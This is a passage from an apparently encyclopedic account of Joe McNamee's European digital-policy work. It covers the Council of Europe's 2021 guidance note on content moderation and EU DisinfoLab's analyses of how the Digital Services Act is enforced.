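On 26 and 27 February 2019, the Council of Europe and the Finnish government held a conference in Helsinki on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. McNamee was the rapporteur, whose job was to report what the speakers said. The Council of Europe's *Governing the Game Changer* (2019) contains an unsigned summary of the discussion that probably draws on his report. Even if he wrote the summary, it is a poor guide to his own opinions.

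According to the summary, several speakers wanted immediate action and thought that AI could have accountability rules, as other complex fields do. They repeatedly cited Cambridge Analytica, the firm that had used Facebook data for political campaigns, as proof that regulators need real powers and that the public learns of such problems late. Some warned that a society that bases its decisions on old data will find it hard to change.

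Those who discussed "ethics" and other non-binding rules were "highly sceptical" of them as a replacement for law, though many thought them a useful addition. McNamee had taken a similar position with Baker a few months earlier. The conference's formal conclusions, which were milder, called for risk assessments, effective remedies and automated processes that a human can scrutinise, and described ethical guidelines and self-regulation as "additional tools".

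McNamee objected to ethics guidelines as a substitute for law. A company can drop its own guidelines when they become expensive, and a person harmed as a result usually has no claim. There is a reasonable case for using guidelines alongside law, though it does not really answer his objection. A company can adopt guidelines in months and revise them when the technology changes, while a law may take years, and guidelines can include detail that a statute leaves out. At the forum in November, Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft described how the company was turning its principles into instructions for engineers, and Clara Neppel of the engineering association IEEE described work on technical standards.

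In May 2019, member governments agreed to start work on a legal framework, and a new committee first met that November. This work led to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. It binds the states that ratify it, but gives them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies, which were McNamee's main concern.

### The guidance note on content moderation

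McNamee's clearest role was in the committee on freedom of expression and digital technologies, where he was the rapporteur for a guidance note on content moderation, meaning companies' decisions to remove, restrict, demote or keep what users post. The committee also drafted a recommendation on the impacts of digital technologies on freedom of expression. Alexandra Borchardt and Cristian Vaccari were the rapporteurs for the recommendation, and McNamee was only one of the members who approved it.

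He had a full draft ready for the first meeting, in September 2020. The committee praised it and asked for much more, including coverage of the ranking and promotion of posts, privacy, and the rights of the people who review disturbing material. All three are in the final text. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) on the second meeting records that the members reviewed the note item by item and agreed on it by consensus on 18 March 2021. The steering committee adopted it in May, and the Council of Europe launched it at a ministerial conference in June, according to the Council's *Meeting Report* (2021) on the third meeting. The note did not need approval from the Committee of Ministers, so it has less authority than a recommendation.

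The document consists of a note of 44 paragraphs and a much longer explanatory memorandum. The committee concentrated on the note in March because the memorandum had drawn no comments on substance in the last round. The memorandum is therefore probably closer to McNamee's own writing, and it repeats some of his older complaints. One is about a notice in Google's search results on "data protection law in Europe", which the 2014 paper had called "ominous". The memorandum also criticises the Commission's reports on its hate speech code for showing no effort to check whether companies had respected free expression, although a Commission official had offered clarifications on that passage.

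The Council of Europe's *Content Moderation* (2021) treats self-regulation and co-regulation as points on a single scale. In the memorandum, self-regulation covers only what companies do without government encouragement. A scheme that a state encourages or negotiates is co-regulation, and the state's human rights duties grow with its involvement. By this definition, most of the "voluntary" schemes that McNamee had attacked at EDRi were co-regulation. He had often rejected such schemes, but the note calls co-regulation generally more suitable than self-regulation for matters of public policy, because the state can then insist on accountability.

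Most of the other principles concern incentives. Liability rules should not be so strict or vague that companies delete legal content to be safe. Many platforms give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with a record of accurate complaints. Under the note, such a report should not count as proof that the platform knew the content was illegal. The note also suggests exploring "trusted de-flaggers", who could ask platforms to restore content. No scheme to tackle serious crimes such as child abuse should go ahead without stating what the police and other authorities will do about the crime itself. McNamee had criticised British web blocking on the same grounds.

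Transparency is the most frequent topic. If a government judges platforms by how much they delete and how fast, they will delete as much as possible as quickly as possible. The note therefore calls for data that show whether a measure achieves its purpose and that researchers can compare between companies and over time. The memorandum cites YouTube's reports under a German law as a bad example, because one category mixed terrorist content with certain kinds of forgery.

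### One wrongly removed post

Suppose a local group uses a social network to announce a lawful demonstration, and the platform's software removes the post two days before the event as incitement to violence. Under the note and memorandum, the platform should first have considered a milder measure, such as a warning label. Unless the matter was urgent, it should have left the post up, told the group which rule the post might have broken and given the group a set time to reply.

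If the platform does remove the post, it should give the precise reason and disclose any use of automation. The notice that replaces the post should not accuse the group of a crime that no court has established. The platform should also keep a copy of the post and the reason for removal, because nobody can review the decision without them. The group should get a timely and fair appeal. It could agree with the platform to use an arbitrator or an online court, but an ordinary court should always be an option.

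Speed matters because a post about a demonstration is useless if it is restored after the event. The memorandum describes how Facebook blocked four climate organisations from sending messages the day before an online protest. Facebook first alleged a copyright or similar infringement, then admitted a mistake, and gradually restored the accounts after the date of the protest. Because the financial loss in such cases is usually close to nothing, the memorandum recommends penalties high enough to deter carelessness, and counts the harm to public debate as well as to the group affected.

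The platform should then record the error, and an independent body should review a sample of the platform's decisions. Too many mistakes should automatically lead to corrections. The records should also show whether opponents of the demonstration organised a wave of false complaints. The state would share responsibility for the result if ministers had previously pressed the platform to remove such posts faster.

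This partly solves a problem that McNamee's earlier essays had left open, which is that courts cannot rule on every post in advance. The platform decides first, and appeals, audits and penalties are meant to hold it accountable. But individual notices, replies and appeals are expensive for a service with millions of removals. The note calls for states to take account of a company's size but does not set a threshold.

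### Later use of the note

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 contains several of the same safeguards, including reasons for removals, internal appeals and out-of-court settlement. The note had little to do with their inclusion, because the Commission had published its proposal in December 2020, and the committee revised the note the following March partly to take account of it. The act obliges platforms to give priority to reports from trusted flaggers, while the note would keep the use of such flaggers optional.

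EU DisinfoLab published an article about the note, which is evidence of attention more than influence. The Committee of Ministers returned to the subject on 8 April 2026 with a recommendation on online safety and the empowerment of users and content creators. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe advocates making users and creators of online content accountable* lists unfair moderation among the problems the recommendation addresses, and Tech Policy Press' *The Council of Europe Shows What Good Platform Regulation Looks Like* (2026) highlights its provisions on collective redress, which would let users bring complaints together. The 2021 note also covered unfair moderation and redress, but these were common themes in platform regulation by 2026, so the overlap does not show that the drafters relied on the note.

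## Work after 2018: consultancy, the European Parliament and EU DisinfoLab

After EDRi, McNamee worked first as a consultant, then as an adviser to a political group in the European Parliament, and then at EU DisinfoLab. The dates of these roles are approximate. The Council of Europe listed him as "Independent Consultant, Ireland" in March 2021, and EU DisinfoLab's team page included him by May 2024, so his time in the Parliament probably fell between those dates. The latest dated evidence that he works at EU DisinfoLab is an article he co-signed on 2 February 2026.

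### Adviser to a political group

Members of the European Parliament sit in groups of like-minded national parties. Each group employs advisers who follow legislation, brief members, draft amendments and work out compromises with the other groups' advisers. Arnika Zinke, who advises the Greens/EFA group on digital policy, has negotiated the AI Act and the DSA, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Arnika Zinke*.

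An adviser to a political group sees drafts that outsiders don't and may write the amendments the group tables, whereas a campaigner can send amendments to parliamentarians and hope that someone tables them. The adviser's amendments go out under a politician's name, and advisers have to work for their group's position even when they disagree with it. At EDRi, McNamee could simply oppose the Copyright Directive, but an adviser usually has to find wording that a majority will accept.

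Neither his Council of Europe biography from his time in the job nor a later one from EU DisinfoLab lists his group or the laws he worked on. The Parliament was dealing with the DSA and the AI Act in those years. Given his background, he may well have worked on one of them, but that is a guess.

### EU DisinfoLab

EU DisinfoLab is a small organisation. In May 2024 it listed eleven people, and only McNamee had "policy" in his title. *Disinformation Conference in Europe Caught Up in Transatlantic Politics* (Jahangir and Fleck, 2026) describes how it brings together researchers, campaign groups, public authorities and technology companies that work on disinformation, publishes reports and holds webinars. Much of this work concerns "foreign information manipulation and interference", the EU's term for deceptive influence campaigns run from abroad.

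McNamee has signed at least three publications there, all about the DSA and all with co-authors.

### "Malicious semi-compliance"

In November 2025, McNamee and Katrīna Luīze Ašmane, a colleague at EU DisinfoLab, argued that large platforms do just enough to appear to obey the DSA, leaving regulators and campaign groups to spend time and money proving otherwise (Ašmane and McNamee, 2025). They called this "malicious semi-compliance" and gave three examples.

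The first example concerns Meta's feeds. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling and to let users switch to it easily. Instagram had one, but Android users had to go through several menus to find it and could not use direct messages while it was on. The app also returned to the profiled feed every time they opened it. Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands, and the court found a breach but let Meta postpone the changes until 31 December 2025. That ruling makes this the best supported of the three examples. Ašmane and McNamee pointed out that auditors had already examined Facebook's recommender systems and found a non-profiled option missing only from Facebook Dating.

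Their second example is how users report illegal content. In preliminary findings, the Commission said that Facebook and Instagram make users go through unnecessary steps to do this. A report of illegal content can make the platform liable if it does not act, as under the older E-Commerce Directive. If the user instead reports a breach of the platform's own terms, the company can remove the post without acknowledging that it was illegal. Ašmane and McNamee argued that this distorts moderation statistics and means that criminals are never prosecuted. The second claim is overstated, because the DSA separately requires hosts to alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

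Ašmane and McNamee (2026) returned to the subject in February, using the term "sludge", the opposite of a nudge, for procedures so tedious that people give up. They cited HateAid, a German non-profit, which counted five clicks to report a breach of a platform's terms and at least 15 to report illegal content. YouTube and TikTok had similar obstacles, such as asking for the same information again by email.

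A report of illegal content must be "adequately substantiated", a phrase from a case between L'Oréal and eBay. This requirement protects platforms, because a general awareness that illegal content exists does not make them liable. Ašmane and McNamee thought it especially malicious for platforms to make such reports difficult when the requirement exists for their benefit. Some of the extra clicks result from the DSA, which calls for reasons, contact details and a declaration of good faith. Those requirements do not explain why platforms put the option to report illegal content at the bottom of a long list, or why they ask users whether they would rather report a breach of the platform's terms.

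At EDRi, McNamee had warned that hosts delete too much when they fear liability, and easier reporting would produce more notices that create liability. But he had also objected to companies replacing the law with their terms of service, which these forms encourage. Neither article discusses whether better forms would lead hosts to delete more out of caution.

The third example is political advertising. Since 10 October 2025, an EU regulation has required disclosure of who paid for a political advert, how much it cost and how the advertiser targeted it. Google and Meta responded by banning such adverts in the EU, and Google deleted its existing archive of them. Meta told a parliamentary committee that the definition of a political advert was too vague and that the consent rules would confuse users. Ašmane and McNamee called the bans "petulant" and noted that political messages continued anyway.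 For instance, a Hungarian group reportedly paid to promote AI-generated videos in the style of the game Minecraft, but Meta's archive did not show the cost because the videos did not formally count as political.

"Semi-compliance" is a poor description of these bans, because no law obliges a company to sell political advertising, but researchers have still lost information. For the DSA, the paper proposed making it more expensive to break the law than to obey it, much as McNamee had argued about AI in 2019.

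### Evidence of election interference

In *Regulatory Challenges & Gaps in Addressing Systemic Platform Abuse* (2025), Sessa, Miguel Serrano and McNamee asked what evidence regulators would need to act against platforms under the DSA. They examined twelve incidents that partner organisations had recorded around elections in Germany, Poland, Moldova and the Czech Republic. For each, they considered whether the problem lay in the content or the behaviour behind it, whether it might be illegal, and whether it broke the platform's own terms.

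Fake accounts, impersonation and sanctions evasion were more revealing than the pro-Russian messages, which were not necessarily illegal. In Poland, researchers found 279 posts on X, with over 1.2 million views, from Doppelgänger, a Russian operation run by a company under EU sanctions. When they reported the posts, X replied that there was no violation. TikTok removed only some of 107 accounts posing as Polish candidates and parties. In Germany, an operation called Overload used 48 X accounts and more than 6,000 bots to spread false claims about terrorist threats.

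These cases are more useful as a guide to collecting evidence than as proof that platforms broke the law. Sessa and her co-authors had no access to the underlying data and accepted their partners' attributions. In the Overload case, nobody had reported the posts to X, so the case cannot show that X ignored a complaint. View counts also measure how many times people saw something, not whether it changed a vote. Sessa and her co-authors acknowledged most of these limits and wrote that their work was not a legal assessment.

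### EU DisinfoLab's unsigned positions

EU DisinfoLab publishes its other positions without a byline. McNamee has probably contributed to some of them, but they are not necessarily his own views.

EU DisinfoLab wants the authorities to enforce the DSA's existing rules. It reported in November 2026 that the Commission had 189 people working on enforcement in June, against an original target of 270 for the year, which the Commission has postponed to the end of 2027. Its article on "Europe's missing watchdogs" warns that many member states lack the national bodies meant to oversee the DSA and the AI Act. Under the DSA, this matters less for the largest platforms, because the Commission supervises them itself, as EU DisinfoLab's *Enforce on the DSA enforcers* explains. But the organisation also accuses the Commission of leaving campaign groups to go to court over clear breaches.

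Other experts agree there is a gap in enforcement. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap experts say* (2026) reports a proposal by Koomen and Zenner for a forum of regulators that would later become an independent agency. National governments have resisted similar ideas because of the cost and the loss of their own powers.

On the AI Act, EU DisinfoLab wants strict enforcement of the bans on manipulative systems and consistent labelling of AI-generated content. It opposes the proposed "simplification" of the act, which it regards as deregulation before the law has fully taken effect.

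It has also refused to join the EU's code on disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments by platforms and others. EU DisinfoLab (2022) said it would stay out "for now", and it still has not joined. In July 2026, EU DisinfoLab (2026) compared the code with the Council of Europe guidance note that McNamee had drafted, and complained that the code neither defines success nor penalises failure. It argued that stopping ten harmful incidents is a good result if only ten were going to happen, but less impressive if there were going to be a hundred. The think tank interface also wants measurable indicators and thinks voluntary rules should complement binding ones. The criticism is fair on targets but less so on audits, since the code became part of the DSA's framework in July 2025 and independent auditors now check the largest platforms' commitments under it.

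### The media exemption

EU DisinfoLab has campaigned against special protection for media content on platforms since the negotiations on the DSA. One proposed amendment would have limited platforms' power to moderate news. The DSA passed without it, but Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act of 2024 contains a weaker version. Media outlets can declare to a very large platform that they are editorially independent and subject to regulation or recognised self-regulation. If the platform accepts the declaration, it must normally give reasons before it removes or demotes the outlet's content for breaking its terms, and allow 24 hours for a reply. The rule does not protect illegal content or prevent measures against systemic risks under the DSA.

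The case for such protection is that a newspaper already answers to the courts and often to a press council, so it should not also have to satisfy a platform's moderators, who may remove an accurate story under the company's own rules. News dates quickly, so a successful appeal a week later is worth little. *The Role of the European Union in Protecting Democracy through Legislation* treats the act as a measure against disinformation because it protects the media. The case for protection is close to McNamee's argument at EDRi against leaving free expression to companies.

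EU DisinfoLab replied that there is little evidence that arbitrary removal of media content is a significant problem, and that an exemption prevents timely moderation of harmful material. It asked for outlets' declarations to be sent automatically to national authorities, which could check them, but the Commission left this out of its guidelines. People vs Big Tech's *MEPs Must Reject "Media Exemption" Loopholes in the DSA* added that press regulators act only after publication and that state-controlled outlets could use an exemption to spread propaganda. It accepted that platforms should not abuse their power over the media.

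These objections are strong against the DSA amendment but weaker against Article 18, which mostly delays a decision by a day. A false story can still do a lot of damage in that time. McNamee's 2021 guidance note would have given ordinary users a similar chance to reply before a removal in non-urgent cases. The note is therefore more consistent with objecting to unchecked declarations than with objecting to the delay.

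### Disinformation and free expression

At EDRi, McNamee opposed government pressure on companies to delete lawful speech, which includes most disinformation. He moderated an EU DisinfoLab webinar on 19 June of an unstated year that took the lawfulness of most disinformation as its starting point. The speaker was Tarlach McGonagle, a professor of media law. According to the announcement, the European Convention obliges states to create conditions in which people can take part in public debate without fear, which may justify some action against disinformation. The announcement did not specify which restrictions would be necessary and proportionate. Because McNamee was the moderator, the event reveals little about his own view.

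His signed articles mostly avoid the conflict because they concern how platforms work. A feed that is not based on profiling or an archive of political adverts does not require anyone to remove a lawful post. Rules against bot networks can also apply whether or not the bots' posts are true.

The report on elections is harder to reconcile with his earlier views. It treats platforms' terms of service as "an additional layer of accountability" and criticises X for not enforcing its own. The DSA now requires companies to apply their terms with regard for users' rights, a safeguard that did not exist when McNamee began attacking rule by terms of service. But the report still calls on companies to police material that no court has examined.

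The EU sanctions that ban Russian outlets such as RT are another difficulty. EU DisinfoLab wants them enforced more strictly. The bans meet part of McNamee's old test, since governments adopted them openly and RT could challenge them in court, but they cover everything an outlet broadcasts, including accurate reports. Enforcement can also involve web blocking, which EDRi fought in his first years there. EU DisinfoLab has written about a French order requiring the internet company Cloudflare to block sanctioned Russian outlets on its DNS service, which translates website names into addresses.

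The DSA can also affect lawful speech indirectly. Very large platforms must reduce risks to elections and public debate, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. A cautious company might respond by demoting anything contentious. McNamee described the same kind of incentive in older liability laws. Appeals and transparency reduce this incentive but do not remove it.

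Some critics regard the whole field as censorship. MCC Brussels, a think tank belonging to a Hungarian college that Viktor Orbán's government endowed, calls EU-funded fact-checking networks "outsourced arms of Brussels's narrative control". It objects in particular to the DSA's trusted flaggers and says 13 out of 37 have received EU money. Funding from the body that enforces the rules is a reasonable concern, and EU DisinfoLab itself campaigns for more EU money for groups like it. But trusted flaggers cannot order a removal, and their special status covers only reports of illegal content.

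When EU DisinfoLab's annual conference opened in Vilnius in October 2026, tape covered the logos of three sponsors: Canada, Lithuania and the EU's diplomatic service. The programme included discussions of whether the United States had become a source of information manipulation in Europe. The diplomatic service told Jahangir and Fleck that it had asked for its logo to be removed because of the programme, although its staff still presented their research at the conference. It was unclear whether any of the three had also withdrawn money.
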